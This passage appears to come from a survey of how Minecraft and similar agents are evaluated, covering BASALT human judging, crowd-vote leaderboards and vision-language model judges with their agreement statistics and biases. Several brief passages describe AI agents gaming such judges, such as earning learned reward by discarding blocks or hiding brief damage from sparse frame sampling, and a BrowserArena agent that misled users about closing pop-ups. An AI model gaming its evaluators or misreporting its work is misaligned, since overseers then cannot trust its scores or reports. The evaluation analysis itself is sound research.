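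Judging a finished object is quick, and the judge may be able to see every side of it. A GDMC judge can walk behind a house, which a BASALT judge could not do. But the judge no longer sees how the object was built. A finished cottage doesn't show whether its builder wandered for ten minutes first, and a judge can spot damage to a village only by knowing what it looked like before. A free-standing snowman has nothing around it to match or damage. Voters on a site that shows such objects judge looks and likeness to the request, which correspond to only some of the questions on BASALT's house form.

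Unpaid voters have no reason to rush through jobs for money, but they also take no quiz and write no justification, so an organiser has much less evidence for spotting careless votes. Self-selection is a bigger problem than carelessness. The voters are people who enjoy looking at AI-made Minecraft builds, and they may share tastes that other players do not have, such as a preference for large and elaborate structures. More votes from the same crowd would not correct for that. Hiding the models' names prevents open favouritism, but a regular visitor may learn to recognise one model's style.

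On MineBench, many people can vote on the same stored build, so a model that happened to produce an unusually good castle keeps the benefit until someone generates a new one. BASALT had the same weakness because it had only a few recordings per agent.

Sites that collect free public votes still cost money to run. SourcePulse's *minebench*, a summary of the project, mentions significant running costs and a sponsor that sells an AI assistant for 3D work. Best of AI lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba among MC-Bench's supporters, and all four make language models of the kind it compares. Such support need not distort the votes, but it is a good reason to publish them.

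There is little evidence that these rankings measure general ability. In All Global News' *AI vs. Human*, Singh says that the leaderboard matches his own experience of the models better than many text-based tests do. According to MineBench's description, its comparisons give a visual indication of a model's "raw intelligence". One user's impression cannot establish that the rankings measure general ability, and a model could rank highly because its developer trained it on a lot of 3D code.

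A model that writes code also skips most of what BASALT tested. It works with exact coordinates, so it never has to find a flat site, keep a wall in view or place a block with the mouse. Gemini models could describe a campfire, but in the SIMA 2 tests, without extra training on gameplay, they succeeded in only 3.2% (Flash-Lite, the smaller model) and 7.0% (Pro) of tasks, even after the researchers had worked on the instructions. A high place on MC-Bench is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on BuildVillageHouse, and GoUp's success on that task would not predict its score for a snowman on MC-Bench.

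### The designs compared

| Design | What people judge | Who judges | How answers become a score | What the score can be compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BASALT, 2022 | Two recordings of the same task on the same seed | 65 paid workers who passed a quiz | TrueSkill for each task, then a normalised average | Other agents in the pool, including two human experts |
| GDMC settlements | Finished settlements on three maps, which the judge explores | 8 to 11 judges a year in 2018–2020, many of them experts | Average of 0–10 scores in four categories | Other entries, and loosely other years through the written scale |
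| Standardised Test Suite | Short recordings that start from a replayed scene | DeepMind's annotators, checked against known answers | Percentage of successes | Any agent or person tested on the same scenarios |
| SIMA and SIMA 2 | Recordings of attempts at one instruction | Several raters per video, usually five; for SIMA, people with 16 hours in the game | Success rate | Agents and people on the same tasks with the same time limits |
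| *Generative Agents* | Five sets of interview answers | 100 paid Prolific participants | TrueSkill from full rankings | The other four sources, including crowd workers |
| MC-Bench and MineBench | Two finished builds from one request | Any visitor | Public votes, turned into a live leaderboard | Other models on the same site at the same time |

Scores from the two pass-or-fail designs are the easiest to compare across agents, since a new agent can take the same test without anyone rejudging the old ones. However, these designs only work for instructions that an agent either carries out or does not. For a task like building a house that suits its village, the GDMC jury is the nearest alternative to BASALT's comparisons.

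### The BASALT tasks since 2022

There seems to have been no BASALT competition after 2022, and none of the later projects described here used its four tasks. SIMA 2 came closest, because the researchers tested it in Minecraft, which its gameplay training had left out. They ran it on 50 combat, gathering and crafting tasks from MineDojo, an existing set of Minecraft tasks, with 15 seeds per task. Code could score all of them from the state of the game. SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 of the 50 tasks, while the original SIMA did so on two. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded in about 19% of first attempts on a subset of 16 tasks.

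These results show progress at tasks such as harvesting coal and fighting zombies, but they don't show whether a 2025 agent could build a pen that holds two animals, or recognise that it has walked into a cave and stop. SIMA 2 would qualify for the BASALT benchmark as it stands, since it sees only the screen and acts only through the keyboard and mouse. Building the house would probably be its hardest task. The SIMA Team lists long, multi-step tasks and a short memory among the agent's weaknesses, and an agent building a house has to remember the plan to go back and finish the fourth wall.

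## Model judges built for gameplay

BASALT's judges spent 273 hours comparing 17 agents. A researcher who trains a new version of an agent every few days cannot repeat that for every version, so several groups have built model judges, which take pictures or recordings of gameplay and return a score or a choice. The early ones compare a clip with a description of the task, or learn to score clips from labelled examples. Later ones send questions to a general vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text.

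### Matching a clip to a description

MineCLIP comes from the MineDojo project of 2022. It adapts CLIP, an OpenAI model with two halves. One half turns a picture into a long list of numbers and the other does the same for a piece of text. Training moves the two lists closer together when the picture and the text belong together. MineCLIP's developers trained it further on a large collection of Minecraft video. To score an agent, a researcher puts in a clip and a task description, such as "hunt a sheep". If a and b are the two lists, the score is their cosine similarity:

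(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

This is close to 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Nobody has to write a reward function, and the calculation takes so little compute that its result can be used as a reward during training.

An agent can score well by producing a picture that looks right, even if it hasn't done the task. If it stands in front of one of the village's existing houses, the picture closely fits "a house in a village", whether or not the agent has placed a block. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) object in *Creative Agents* that nobody knows how closely this similarity follows success at the task.

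Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MCU*, measured how closely it follows human preferences. Experienced players watched two recordings of the same task and said which was better, and the researchers checked whether MineCLIP favoured the same one. They report the result as an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the answer "A is better", precision is the share of the model's answers that people agreed with, and recall is the share of people's answers that the model matched. If A and B win equally often, tossing a coin gives an F1 of about 50%. MineCLIP's F1 averaged 34.6%, with 73% on mining tasks and 0% on exploration. A model could score 0% without always being wrong. If it always preferred B, it would be right half the time when A and B win equally often, but it would be useless as a judge.

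Zheng and colleagues think MineCLIP struggles with events that unfold over time. That would explain why it did best on mining, where the right block often fills the screen, and worst on exploration, where success can look many different ways.

### A reward model trained on rules

The 2021 BASALT team NotYourRL trained its own scorer. As Shah and colleagues describe it, an image-processing network takes a short clip and estimates how much reward it deserves. The method the team followed puts the estimates for two clips into the Bradley-Terry formula, in place of agents' strengths, to predict which clip a person would prefer. Training adjusts the network to make the preferences in its examples as probable as possible. The agent then trains to earn the predicted reward and produces new clips, and the cycle repeats.

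The team labelled its pairs by rule (human over agent, agent over random play, later over earlier). The network was more than 80% accurate, but the agent did not visibly improve.

The accuracy figure measures agreement with these rules, and a network can score well without following all of them. Suppose half of the pairs compare a human clip with an agent's, a quarter compare an agent's clip with random play, and a quarter compare a late clip with an early one. A network that always recognised human and random play, but guessed which clip came later, would be right 87.5% of the time. Shah and colleagues do not report the actual proportions.

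The rules also don't compare the quality of different agents' waterfalls. The only labels that distinguish between agent clips rank later clips above earlier ones, on the assumption that most of the reward comes near the end of an episode. This is reasonable for a person who spends four minutes climbing and then pours the water, but an agent that wanders for the whole episode gets the same labels, so its last minute counts as better than its first. On the house task, the network could have learned that a shrinking stock of blocks at the bottom of the screen means a later clip, and the agent could then earn reward by throwing its blocks away.

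Shah and colleagues think real human labels would most likely have helped, which is plausible, though they did not test it. A more useful check on the network would have been to compare its judgments with a person's on pairs of agent clips from the same point in their episodes, because those are the distinctions an agent needs to improve.

### Choosing between two screenshots

By 2023, researchers could ask a general model for a judgment in ordinary words. Zhang and colleagues built four agents that construct buildings in Minecraft and gave them 20 instructions, such as "A pyramid in Minecraft built of sandstone" and "A huge Minecraft volcano built of ice". They then had GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, judge screenshots of the results.

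For each instruction, GPT-4V received two buildings by different agents, along with the instruction. The prompt cast it as "a critic with high aesthetic ability" and asked whether the left or the right building was better, with no option for a draw. It was to consider four aspects:

- Correctness: whether the building fits the instruction.
- Complexity: whether it is large and elaborate.
- Quality: whether it looks good.
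- Functionality: whether it has what a building needs, such as windows and an entrance.

The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings. In a separate test, GPT-4V scored each building on the four aspects, and the sum was the building's overall score.

Forty-nine people answered the same questions as GPT-4V. In the left-or-right test, GPT-4V chose the same building as the majority of them 62.5% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The test had 120 comparisons, from the six pairings of four agents on each of 20 instructions, so the margin of error is about 9 points either way. GPT-4V's scores and the average human scores put two buildings in the same order 67% of the time overall. On single aspects, this ranged from 52%, which is indistinguishable from guessing, to 71%.

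The overall rankings agreed better than one would expect from these figures. GPT-4V and the human evaluators ranked the same agents first and second, and differed only on the order of the last two, which were close. Averaging over 20 buildings removes much of the noise in single judgments. With only four agents, however, two random rankings would have the same first and second places one time in twelve.

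The results do not suggest that GPT-4V also favoured buildings by agents that used GPT models, although three of the agents used GPT-4 or GPT-4V to write their building code. People ranked the one agent without a GPT controller last, whereas GPT-4V ranked it above an agent that used plain GPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a VLM can be a good evaluator for creative tasks. Their data support a weaker claim, that a 2023 model could tell which of several agents were better from an average over many buildings. The test also left out much of what makes BASALT's videos hard to judge, because GPT-4V saw only the finished building, as voters on MC-Bench do.

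### Scoring against written criteria

Zheng and colleagues wanted a judge for thousands of different tasks. MCU, short for Minecraft Universe, contains 3,452 small tasks, from mining stone to decorating a cave, and its researchers argue that BEDD's reliance on human ratings limits how far it can scale. Their evaluator, AutoEval, runs in four steps:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, receives the task description and writes criteria for it under six headings: task progress, action control, material usage, task efficiency, error recognition and creative attempts.
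2. Software takes one frame in every 30 from the recording.
3. GPT-4o receives these frames with the criteria, lists the evidence it finds under each heading and gives a score from 0 to 1.
4. To compare two recordings, the software compares their scores.

The prompt includes sample criteria for building a house. Task progress covers whether the agent builds four walls, a roof and a door. Creative attempts include "uniquely shaped rooms" and furniture.

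In AutoEval, GPT-4o writes new criteria for each task, so BASALT's instructions for BuildVillageHouse would probably lead to a criterion about the style of the village. But the prompt excludes artistic qualities from task progress, so style would have to count under another heading. Rewarding creativity could even work against the task, because the BASALT organisers wanted only slight deviations from the neighbouring houses. AutoEval also returns six scores and no overall verdict, so a researcher would have to decide how much each score counts, which BASALT left to the judge.

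The evidence makes some errors easy to find. In one printed example, an agent tried to build a snow golem, a creature that comes to life when a player puts a pumpkin on two stacked snow blocks. GPT-4o wrote that the agent had stacked the blocks and added the pumpkin but that no golem had appeared, and it gave partial credit for progress. A person can check each of these statements against the video but has to search for the right moment, because the example has no timestamps.

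Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4o did worse in early tests when they asked it for scores without any criteria. They refer readers to a table for the result, but that table compares different judge models and has no row for scoring without criteria. The size of the benefit is therefore unknown. The table does show how much depends on the choice of model:

| F1 score (%) | Survival | Building | Crafting | Mining | Exploring | Average |
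|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineCLIP | 11 | 45 | 44 | 73 | 0 | 34.6 |
| AutoEval with MiniCPM, an open model | 65 | 43 | 80 | 59 | 53 | 60.0 |
| AutoEval with JarvisVLA, a model trained to play Minecraft | 73 | 62 | 73 | 84 | 65 | 71.4 |
| AutoEval with GPT-4o | 100 | 85 | 62 | 73 | 100 | 84.0 |

GPT-4o scored highest on average but below both open models on crafting. The scores come from 236 pairs, or about 47 per category if the categories were equal in size, so a ten-point gap within a category may be chance. The version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and a newer model may do better or have different weaknesses.

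### What the 91.5% measures

The abstract of *MCU* claims "91.5% alignment with human ratings". The figure is the average F1 over the six headings, and it comes from the comparisons, in which people chose between two recordings. A separate test, in which people gave scores to 227 single recordings, produced correlations:

| Heading | F1 on comparisons (%) | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
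| Task progress | 84 | 0.78 |
| Action control | 96 | 0.76 |
| Error recognition | 86 | 0.68 |
| Creative attempts | 100 | 0.63 |
| Task efficiency | 92 | 0.75 |
| Material usage | 91 | 0.70 |
| Average | 91.5 | |

Task progress is the heading closest to the question of who did the task better, and it has the lowest F1. The average F1 is higher because it includes headings such as creative attempts, where GPT-4o scored a perfect 100 on the comparisons but had the weakest correlation with people's scores. This is probably because agents rarely do anything creative. The four agents in MCU's standard test earned only 5 to 6% under that heading in the easier setting, so most pairs were probably ties, and the pairs with a winner may have been obvious.

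Excluding ties can raise the agreement figure. Annotators could answer that A was better, that B was better, that the two tied or that both were bad, and Zheng and colleagues kept only the pairs with a winner. In BASALT's 2022 data, judges called a draw in 28 to 44% of comparisons. Suppose people call 40 of 100 pairs a draw, and the model matches their choice on 84% of the other 60, which is about 50 pairs. If the model gives equal scores to half of the draws and picks a winner in the rest, it agrees with people on about 70 of the 100 pairs. Zheng and colleagues do not report how many pairs they removed, or what they did when GPT-4o gave both recordings the same score.

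The pairs could also compare a human player with an agent. Such pairs are usually easier to judge than pairs of agents with similar faults, and the 91.5% figure combines both kinds.

Twenty experienced players each spent an hour comparing recordings, after passing a quiz adapted from BASALT's with the pass mark raised from 65% to 75%. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often two of these players chose the same recording, so the 84 and the 91.5 cannot be compared with a rate of agreement between humans.

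For the scores, GPT-4o agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with each other. On task progress, the correlation was 0.83 between two people who scored the same recording and 0.78 between GPT-4o and people. On creativity, the figures were 0.69 and 0.63. This is the best evidence in the paper that GPT-4o judged much as a person would.

The correlation with human scores is limited evidence because the 227 scores cover only about 50 tasks, with four or five recordings per task. Some tasks are easy for every agent, and others are too hard for all of them. A judge could therefore correlate with people by giving high scores on easy tasks and low scores on hard ones, without telling one agent from another. Ranking agents requires telling them apart on the same task, and only the comparisons tested that.

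### Progress without instructions

MCU's results also suggest that an agent can score well on task progress without knowing what the task is. MCU tested two versions of VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft model, which receives no instructions. On the navigation tasks, one version averaged 0.75, against 0.73 for STEVE-1, an agent that follows written instructions. VPT learned from videos of people playing, and people explore a great deal, so it can score well on these tasks by exploring as it would have done anyway.

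MCU also has a waterfall task, which is its closest match to BASALT. The version of VPT that OpenAI trained to find diamonds scored 0.25 on it, GROOT, which imitates a video of the task, scored 0.15, and STEVE-1 scored 0.05. All these scores are low, and the differences may be noise or lucky use of a bucket. GPT-4o may also have given partial credit for something other than a waterfall. BASALT's form avoids this uncertainty because it has a direct question about whether the player made one.

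The savings are the main reason to accept such uncertainties. Zheng and colleagues report that AutoEval labelled 30 samples 4.8 times faster than people did, at 8.1 times lower cost. At the same cost ratio, a BASALT comparison would cost about 60 cents instead of 4.87 dollars. The ratio depends on wages, the price of the model and the length of the recordings, since providers charge by the amount of input. A researcher also has to pay people to check the model before trusting it on a new kind of task.

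### Asking only what happened

A model judge can also answer factual questions while a fixed rule computes the score from its answers. *A Large-Scale Benchmark for Interactive Visual Intelligence* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for PlaySuite, a benchmark of 5,734 small independent games. The games share no scoring system, and writing a reward function for each would be impractical.

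Their judge is Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model. It receives one frame per second of a recording that lasts about five minutes, together with a description of the game. The prompt tells it not to rate quality, skill or progress. It has to report whether certain events are visible, such as a rise in the score or a victory screen, and give the time of each. When unsure, it should answer no. A rule then picks the highest level whose condition is met:

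| Level | Condition |
|---|---|
| 4, Completed | A victory or completion screen appears |
| 3, Substantial | The player completes a checkpoint or objective, or both enters a new area and raises a score or resource count |
| 2, Partial | The player enters a new area or raises a score or resource count |
| 1, Minimal | The game visibly responds to the player, with at least two different interactions |
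| 0, None | None of the above |

This design separates mistakes of perception from mistakes of judgment. If a score looks wrong, a researcher can check the event the model reported against that moment in the video. If the rule is wrong, the researcher can change it and recalculate the levels without running the model again.

To check the judge, six people independently labelled 60 recordings without knowing which agent had played. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.624, and it fell to 0.605 when the model was added as a seventh rater. The drop is small partly because only six of the 21 pairs of raters include the model. If the spread of the ratings stayed the same, agreement between the model and a person was about (21 × 0.605 − 15 × 0.624) / 6, or 0.56. This is somewhat lower than the agreement between people, although with 60 recordings the difference could be chance.

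Varghese and colleagues also tried three other models on the same recordings:

| Model judge | Agreement with people on events | Level within one of a person's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83.9% | 91.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Molmo2-8B | 77.9% | 81.2% |
| Another person | not reported | 93.0% |

The larger Qwen model did no better on events and only slightly better on levels, so the researchers kept the small one, which needs less computing power. It can process about 277 five-minute recordings an hour on a single high-end graphics processor.

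Gemma's results show a weakness of the rule. Gemma matched people on events nearly as often as the Qwen models did, but its levels were much further off. A single mistake can change the level a lot. For example, if a model takes a "game over" screen for a victory screen, which the prompt warns against, a run that deserves a 1 gets a 4. A researcher choosing between model judges therefore needs to know which events each one gets wrong, as well as how many.

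Agreement within one level is a lenient standard here. In the full benchmark, more than 80% of the runs on the larger set of games scored 0 or 1 for every agent. If the 60 test recordings were similar, a judge that always answered 1 would nearly always be within one level. Alpha is the better measure because it corrects for this.

Four of the 14 agents in the benchmark also come from the Qwen family, and two of them made the most progress on the larger set of games when agents received no record of their earlier moves. The judge sees only the game, not the agent's name or written reasoning, which makes favouritism less likely than when models grade one another's text. But the human check pools all the agents, so it would not reveal a bias towards one family.

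Most of PlaySuite's games have levels, scores or endings. BuildVillageHouse has none of these, and the rule would give strange results. An agent that dug up a block of dirt in a new part of the village would reach level 3, because it would have entered a new area and raised a count on the screen. An agent that built a lovely house without leaving its starting area or picking anything up might stay at level 1. The method could still work with a different list of events, such as an enclosed room, a roof, a door, damage to another house and a final tour. These events are close to the yes-or-no questions on BASALT's forms, and neither list covers whether the house suits the village.

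The researchers also supply a viewer that shows the model's findings alongside the video, so that people can correct them without starting from scratch. This saves time on events the model wrongly reported, but it helps less with events the model missed, because a reviewer who jumps between reported moments does not watch the rest of the recording.

### What the sampled frames leave out

All the VLM judges that work from recordings receive still frames taken at intervals. Minecraft runs at 20 steps per second, so a full 12-minute house episode has 14,400 frames, more than even a large model could easily process. A judge that receives 36 evenly spaced frames gets one every 20 seconds.

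The chance that an event appears in at least one frame is the time it stays on screen divided by the gap between frames, up to a maximum of 100%. Suppose an agent knocks a hole in a neighbour's wall, looks at it for one second and turns away:

| Frames taken from 12 minutes | Gap between frames | Chance of catching one second | Chance of catching five seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36, evenly spaced | 20 seconds | 5% | 25% |
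| 480, one in 30 as in AutoEval | 1.5 seconds | 67% | 100% |
| 720, one per second as in PlaySuite | 1 second | 100% | 100% |

A model judge given a few dozen frames would probably report no harm to the village. It would assess the finished house much more accurately, because the house may stay in view for a minute during the tour. Sparse sampling therefore favours agents that cause brief damage and show their finished work for a long time.

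A single frame with a hole in a wall does not show who made the hole, since some villages have damaged or unfinished buildings. The model also needs a frame from before the damage. How smoothly an agent turns its view affects how human it looks, but frames a second or more apart barely show this. Items in a crafting menu can also move in a fraction of a second, which might be part of the reason GPT-4o did worst on crafting tasks in MCU.

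Shrinking frames can also remove fine detail. PlaySuite reduces each frame to at most 512 by 288 pixels, which is 64% of the pixels in MCU's 640 by 360 image. A judge can still read a victory screen at that size, but may not be able to see that one fence post is missing on the far side of an animal pen.

In the waterfall task, the last frame serves as the photograph, and sampling can miss it. If software takes every 30th frame of a five-minute episode, starting with the first, it stops 29 frames before the end. An agent that turned towards its waterfall in the final second would get no credit for the picture. Always including the last frame fixes this and adds only one frame to the sample.

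People also miss things, and many of BASALT's judges probably did not watch long recordings in full. A model given 480 frames from each episode at least covers the whole episode evenly.

Adding more frames soon exceeds the amount of input a model can accept at once. PlaySuite's judge can accept 65,536 tokens (the units of model input), and five minutes of video already takes tens of thousands. Two 12-minute house episodes last almost five times as long, so they would probably not fit at the same settings. AutoEval avoids this problem by scoring each recording separately, but its judge can't compare recordings side by side, which helped BASALT's judges spot differences.

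An organiser with a limited number of frames would do better to choose them by what happens in the game. MCU's software can record the game's internal state for evaluation, although agents may not use it. An organiser could log each time the agent breaks a block or hits a villager, and give the model judge one frame from just before and one from just after.

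## Whether a model judge can stand in for people

A model judge could replace people in three senses. It could give the same verdict as a person on a single match, for example that the left player's house suits the village better. It could rank a set of agents in the same order as people do, even if it often disagrees about particular matches. Or it could agree with people about absolute quality, such as whether a house is any good.

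A model judge can do well by one user's standard and badly by another's, because users need different things from it. An organiser awarding prizes needs the entries ranked correctly. A developer who rewards an agent after every episode needs the right verdict on each one. A player deciding whether to let an agent build in their village needs to know if the result will be acceptable.

### Verdicts, rankings and absolute quality

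Diao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured all three on the same material in *VibeVideoBench*. They gave nine AI systems 239 written briefs for videos, from classroom lessons to a reconstruction of a Super Mario level. Each system had an hour to write code that produced the pictures and sound. Three panels of AI models scored every video from 1 to 5 on five qualities. People then watched pairs of videos made from the same brief, without knowing which systems had made them, and could choose one, call a tie or mark both as bad.

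The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the panel and the people put the nine systems in the same order.

| Panel | Rank correlation with people | Same choice as people, when the panel did not tie | Ties, when people chose a winner | Same choice, counting a tie as half right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.98 | 70.5% | 18% | 67% |
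| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.80 | 73.3% | 46% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with a Qwen model for sound | 0.90 | 69.6% | 14% | 67% |
| Average of the three | 0.98 | 73.3% | 6% | 72% |

With nine systems, 0.98 means the two orders differ by one swap of neighbours. On single pairs, even the averaged panels disagreed with people more than a quarter of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash looks as good as the average only because the third column leaves out the pairs on which it tied. 70% of its scores were 4s, so it often gave two videos the same score. MCU's automatic judge may have the same problem, since Zheng and colleagues allow it only five scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1).

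Agreement also depends on how close the match is. The averaged panels agreed with people 86% of the time when the panels' scores for the two videos differed by at least 0.5, and 63% of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.2, as they did for about a third of the pairs. The 63% figure is more relevant to BASALT, because its software was designed to choose close matches.

A model judge can rank agents correctly despite many wrong verdicts because many of the errors cancel out. Suppose people prefer agent A to agent B in 70% of matches, and a model agrees with people 73% of the time whichever agent they choose. The model then prefers A in 0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27 = 59% of matches. Over 100 matches it will put A ahead about 96% of the time, but it will make A's lead look much smaller than it is.

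More matches would not correct a model judge's mistakes when they favour a particular agent. Diao and colleagues found that people chose GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 16 points less often than the panels did, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 11 points more often. These errors had little effect on the ranking because the two systems were at the bottom with both kinds of judge, but if the systems had been mid-table, the errors could have moved each one past its neighbours.

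A high rank correlation is also easier to get when some agents are much better or worse than the rest. In BASALT's 2022 pool, a judge that ranked the two human experts first and the random agent last, and put the other 14 agents in random order, would average a rank correlation of 0.44 with the human ranking. Anyone who tests a model judge on BASALT should therefore report the correlation for the competing teams alone.

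The panels did worst on absolute quality. They gave an average score of 3.81 to pairs that people marked as both bad and 3.83 to pairs with a clear winner. They also disagreed about how often a system failed no core requirement. For Claude Opus 5.5, the three panels' figures were 84%, 93% and 52% of tasks. A BASALT organiser would have trouble using such a judge to tell whether a draw was between two good houses or two failures.

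### How close these tests are to gameplay

The videos in VibeVideoBench are about as long as BASALT's, with a typical target of two minutes and a maximum of about fifteen. But their makers designed them for an audience, so the important things are usually in view. The panels also had an average of about 54 written checks per task. A judge has much less help with a recording of an agent looking for flat ground.

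*WMEval* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to games in appearance. It tested world models, which generate video that responds to a player's controls. A model judge scored how well each generated scene matched its description, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with human evaluation. If the researchers calculated this over the five world models in their results table, the judge's ranking again differed from the human one by a single swap of neighbours, and a random order would do at least as well 4% of the time. The correlation does not show whether the judge's scores were too high, since adding 0.2 to every score would leave the order unchanged. Nobody in these videos was trying to complete a task, so the test also does not show whether a model can recognise a job done well.

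Another part of WMEval is more useful as an example for BASALT. In one scene, a rolling ball sets off a chain of impacts and falling blocks. The researchers ran the same model-judging procedure on the physics simulator's videos as on the generated ones. It found the complete chain in 13 of 15 simulator videos, compared with 3 of 15 from one world model. The two misses are a rough measure of the judge's error, because the simulator is the reference for what should happen. A BASALT organiser could run the same check with the expert players' recordings. If the model judge finds no house in an expert's recording, a person can quickly check whether it missed one.

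In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on agents that carry out tasks on websites. As in BASALT, a user watches two agents attempt the same task and answers left, right or tie. The researchers gave two models 25 of these comparisons, with an animated recording of each attempt and a written trace of the agent's goals and actions. GPT-4o gave the same answer as the original user in 68% of cases and o4-mini in 58%.

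GPT-4o did better without the recordings. It agreed with the user 79% of the time with only the traces and 48% with only the recordings, although its reported confidence was higher with only the recordings. That is discouraging for BASALT, whose agents leave recordings and no written account. But the sample is small, with a margin of error of about 18 points on each figure, and both models are old.

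In Minecraft, the game's log of blocks placed and broken would be safer to rely on than an agent's account of what it did. In BrowserArena, the agent that used DeepSeek-R1 consistently misled users about whether it had closed pop-up banners, which it could not see.

Newer models still have trouble with some visual details. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on computer-generated photographs of solar installations and vehicle repairs, asking what each photograph showed and whether it was acceptable proof of the work. The models read most text very well but were much weaker at judging small parts and how things touch or line up. The best score for judging whether a wire touched the roof was 0.74 out of 1, and on average the models called an upright tape measure tilted 75% of the time. A judge of animal pens has to notice similar details, such as a missing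 fence post or a gate that does not meet the fence. However, *RealityBench* used single images, and a recording may show the fence from several angles.

The most direct evidence still comes from MCU, whose judge reached an F1 score of 84% on task progress in Minecraft. There seems to be no published test of a model judge on BASALT's four tasks. A simple test would be to show a model the released pairs of videos and count how often it agrees with the human judge.

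### The yardstick of a second person

A model that agrees with a person 73% of the time may be a poor judge or an excellent one, depending on how often a second person would agree. Leave out draws, and suppose that each person independently gives the answer that most people would give with probability q. Two people then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

Diao and colleagues do not report how often two people made the same choice, so their model's 73% agreement with people could be as good as a typical person's or clearly worse. If each person gives the majority's answer 84% of the time, two people agree 73% of the time. The model would then match a typical person but fall well short of the best possible score, 84%, which it would get by always giving the majority's answer. If two people agreed 86% of the time, roughly the rate among the annotators who compared robot videos for *R2S-Eval*,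 a model at 73% would be clearly worse than a person.

BrowserArena collected 165 new human judgments on the 25 comparisons. Pairs of the new judges agreed 57.6% of the time, and the majority of the new judges agreed with the original user on 63.2% of the comparisons. GPT-4o's 68% is no worse than that. The 68% and 63.2% fit 19 comparisons better than 25, as 13 and 12 out of 19, so they may differ by a single case. Anupam and colleagues conclude that there is a sizeable gap between models and people, but these figures do not show one for GPT-4o.

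There may be a gap between model judges and people on comparisons with a clear winner. When the researchers left out ties, agreement between the new judges rose to 83%, and their majority always matched the original user. A fair comparison would also need the models' results without ties. The original users also had an advantage over later judges, because they wrote the tasks and knew what they wanted.

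RealityBench compared models with a single person. Six people rated the photographs in the sample, and most of them agreed with the majority of the others on 76 to 92% of the images. The researchers used these ratings to tune a program that scores each image from the exact positions of the objects in it, then compared both models and people with the program. The best model had an F1 of 0.61, and a single person had 0.59. Perrault and colleagues conclude that they cannot distinguish the strongest models from one rater. The 95% interval for the person's result runs from 0.50 to 0.67, so the test could miss a real difference.

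Failing to find a difference is not the same as showing that two judges are equally good. The alternative annotator test deals with this by requiring evidence that the model is not much worse than a person:

1. At least three people and the model judge the same matches.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and checks, for each match, whether that person or the model agrees better with the remaining people.
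3. The researcher sets an allowance for the model, because it is cheaper. A typical allowance is 10 percentage points when the alternative is crowd workers and 20 when it is experts.
4. The model beats the left-out person if its results are better than that person's minus the allowance, by more than chance would explain.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

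For example, take 100 matches in which the left-out person and the model do equally well on 70, the person does better on 18 and the model does better on 12. The model is 6 points behind, within an allowance of 10. But the standard error of that gap is about 5.4 points, so the model could easily be more than 10 points worse, and it fails the test. With the same proportions over 1,000 matches, the standard error is 1.7 points and the model counts as beating this person.

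Collecting three human answers for each of 1,000 matches would cost about 14,600 dollars at BASALT's price, nearly as much as the whole 2022 evaluation. This makes sense only for a judge that many researchers will use for a long time. Passing would also show only that the model can replace one person, which is the right standard for BASALT, where most matches had one answer, but too low for a competition that uses a panel.

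### Biases measured on pictures and video

A model may favour its own work or that of related models. Diao and colleagues could test this because three of the systems in their benchmark used models that also served as judges. They compared each panel's scores with the other two panels' scores for the same videos. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored its own system's videos 0.16 points higher than the other panels did, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own 0.20 points higher. Gemini 4 Argon showed no clear preference for its own.

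These differences are small on a five-point scale, but the best of the nine systems scored only 0.66 points above the worst. Even so, only the last two places changed when the researchers recalculated the ranking without each system's own model as a judge. Excluding related judges would not remove every bias, though. Gemini 4 Argon scored GPT-5.6 Sol's videos 0.32 points lower than the other panels did, a larger effect than either case of self-preference.

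To find out what a judge misses, the researchers damaged 30 finished videos. They used ten kinds of defect, including blurring, freezing or blacking out 30% of the running time, swapping the two halves, and delaying the sound. Gemini 4 Argon judged each video once undamaged and with five of the defects, without being told about the changes. It identified every picture defect and every swap. It never detected sound that was 0.5 or 1.5 seconds late, and its reports often praised the timing.

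The judge also mentioned the swapped halves in all 15 reports, yet it passed the videos on most of the checks that the swap should have made them fail. It took points off for general picture quality and logic instead. A BASALT judge with the same weakness might mention a hole in a neighbour's wall and still answer that the player did no harm. An organiser could test for this by cutting the final tour out of an expert's house recording or adding a few seconds of damage, then checking which answers change. The defects should be brief, because a wall that breaks in one second is much harder to notice than a picture that stays blurred for a third of a video.

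A judge that compares two videos may also favour one side. The VibeVideoBench panels avoided this by scoring each video separately, which probably contributed to their many ties. In a side-by-side comparison, the organiser can show each pair twice with the sides swapped. If the software assigns the sides at random, a model that answers "left" regardless of the videos in a fifth of matches does no more damage than the same share of random human answers, but if one agent always appears on the left, this bias unfairly raises that agent's score.

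Models that judge text often prefer longer answers. It is less clear whether they prefer longer gameplay, because a long recording contains more signs of progress and more mistakes. A researcher could test this by cutting a stretch in which the agent stands still and checking whether the verdict changes.

Polish may matter more in Minecraft, where an agent that moves smoothly and ends on a well-framed view may look competent to a model as well as to a person. WMEval found a related problem with an automatic measure of visual similarity. On the scene with the rolling ball, two world models scored almost the same (0.60 and 0.61), although one preserved the full chain of events in only 3 of 15 videos. A measure of how good a recording looks therefore cannot replace a check on what happened in it.

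### Choosing and training agents with the judge

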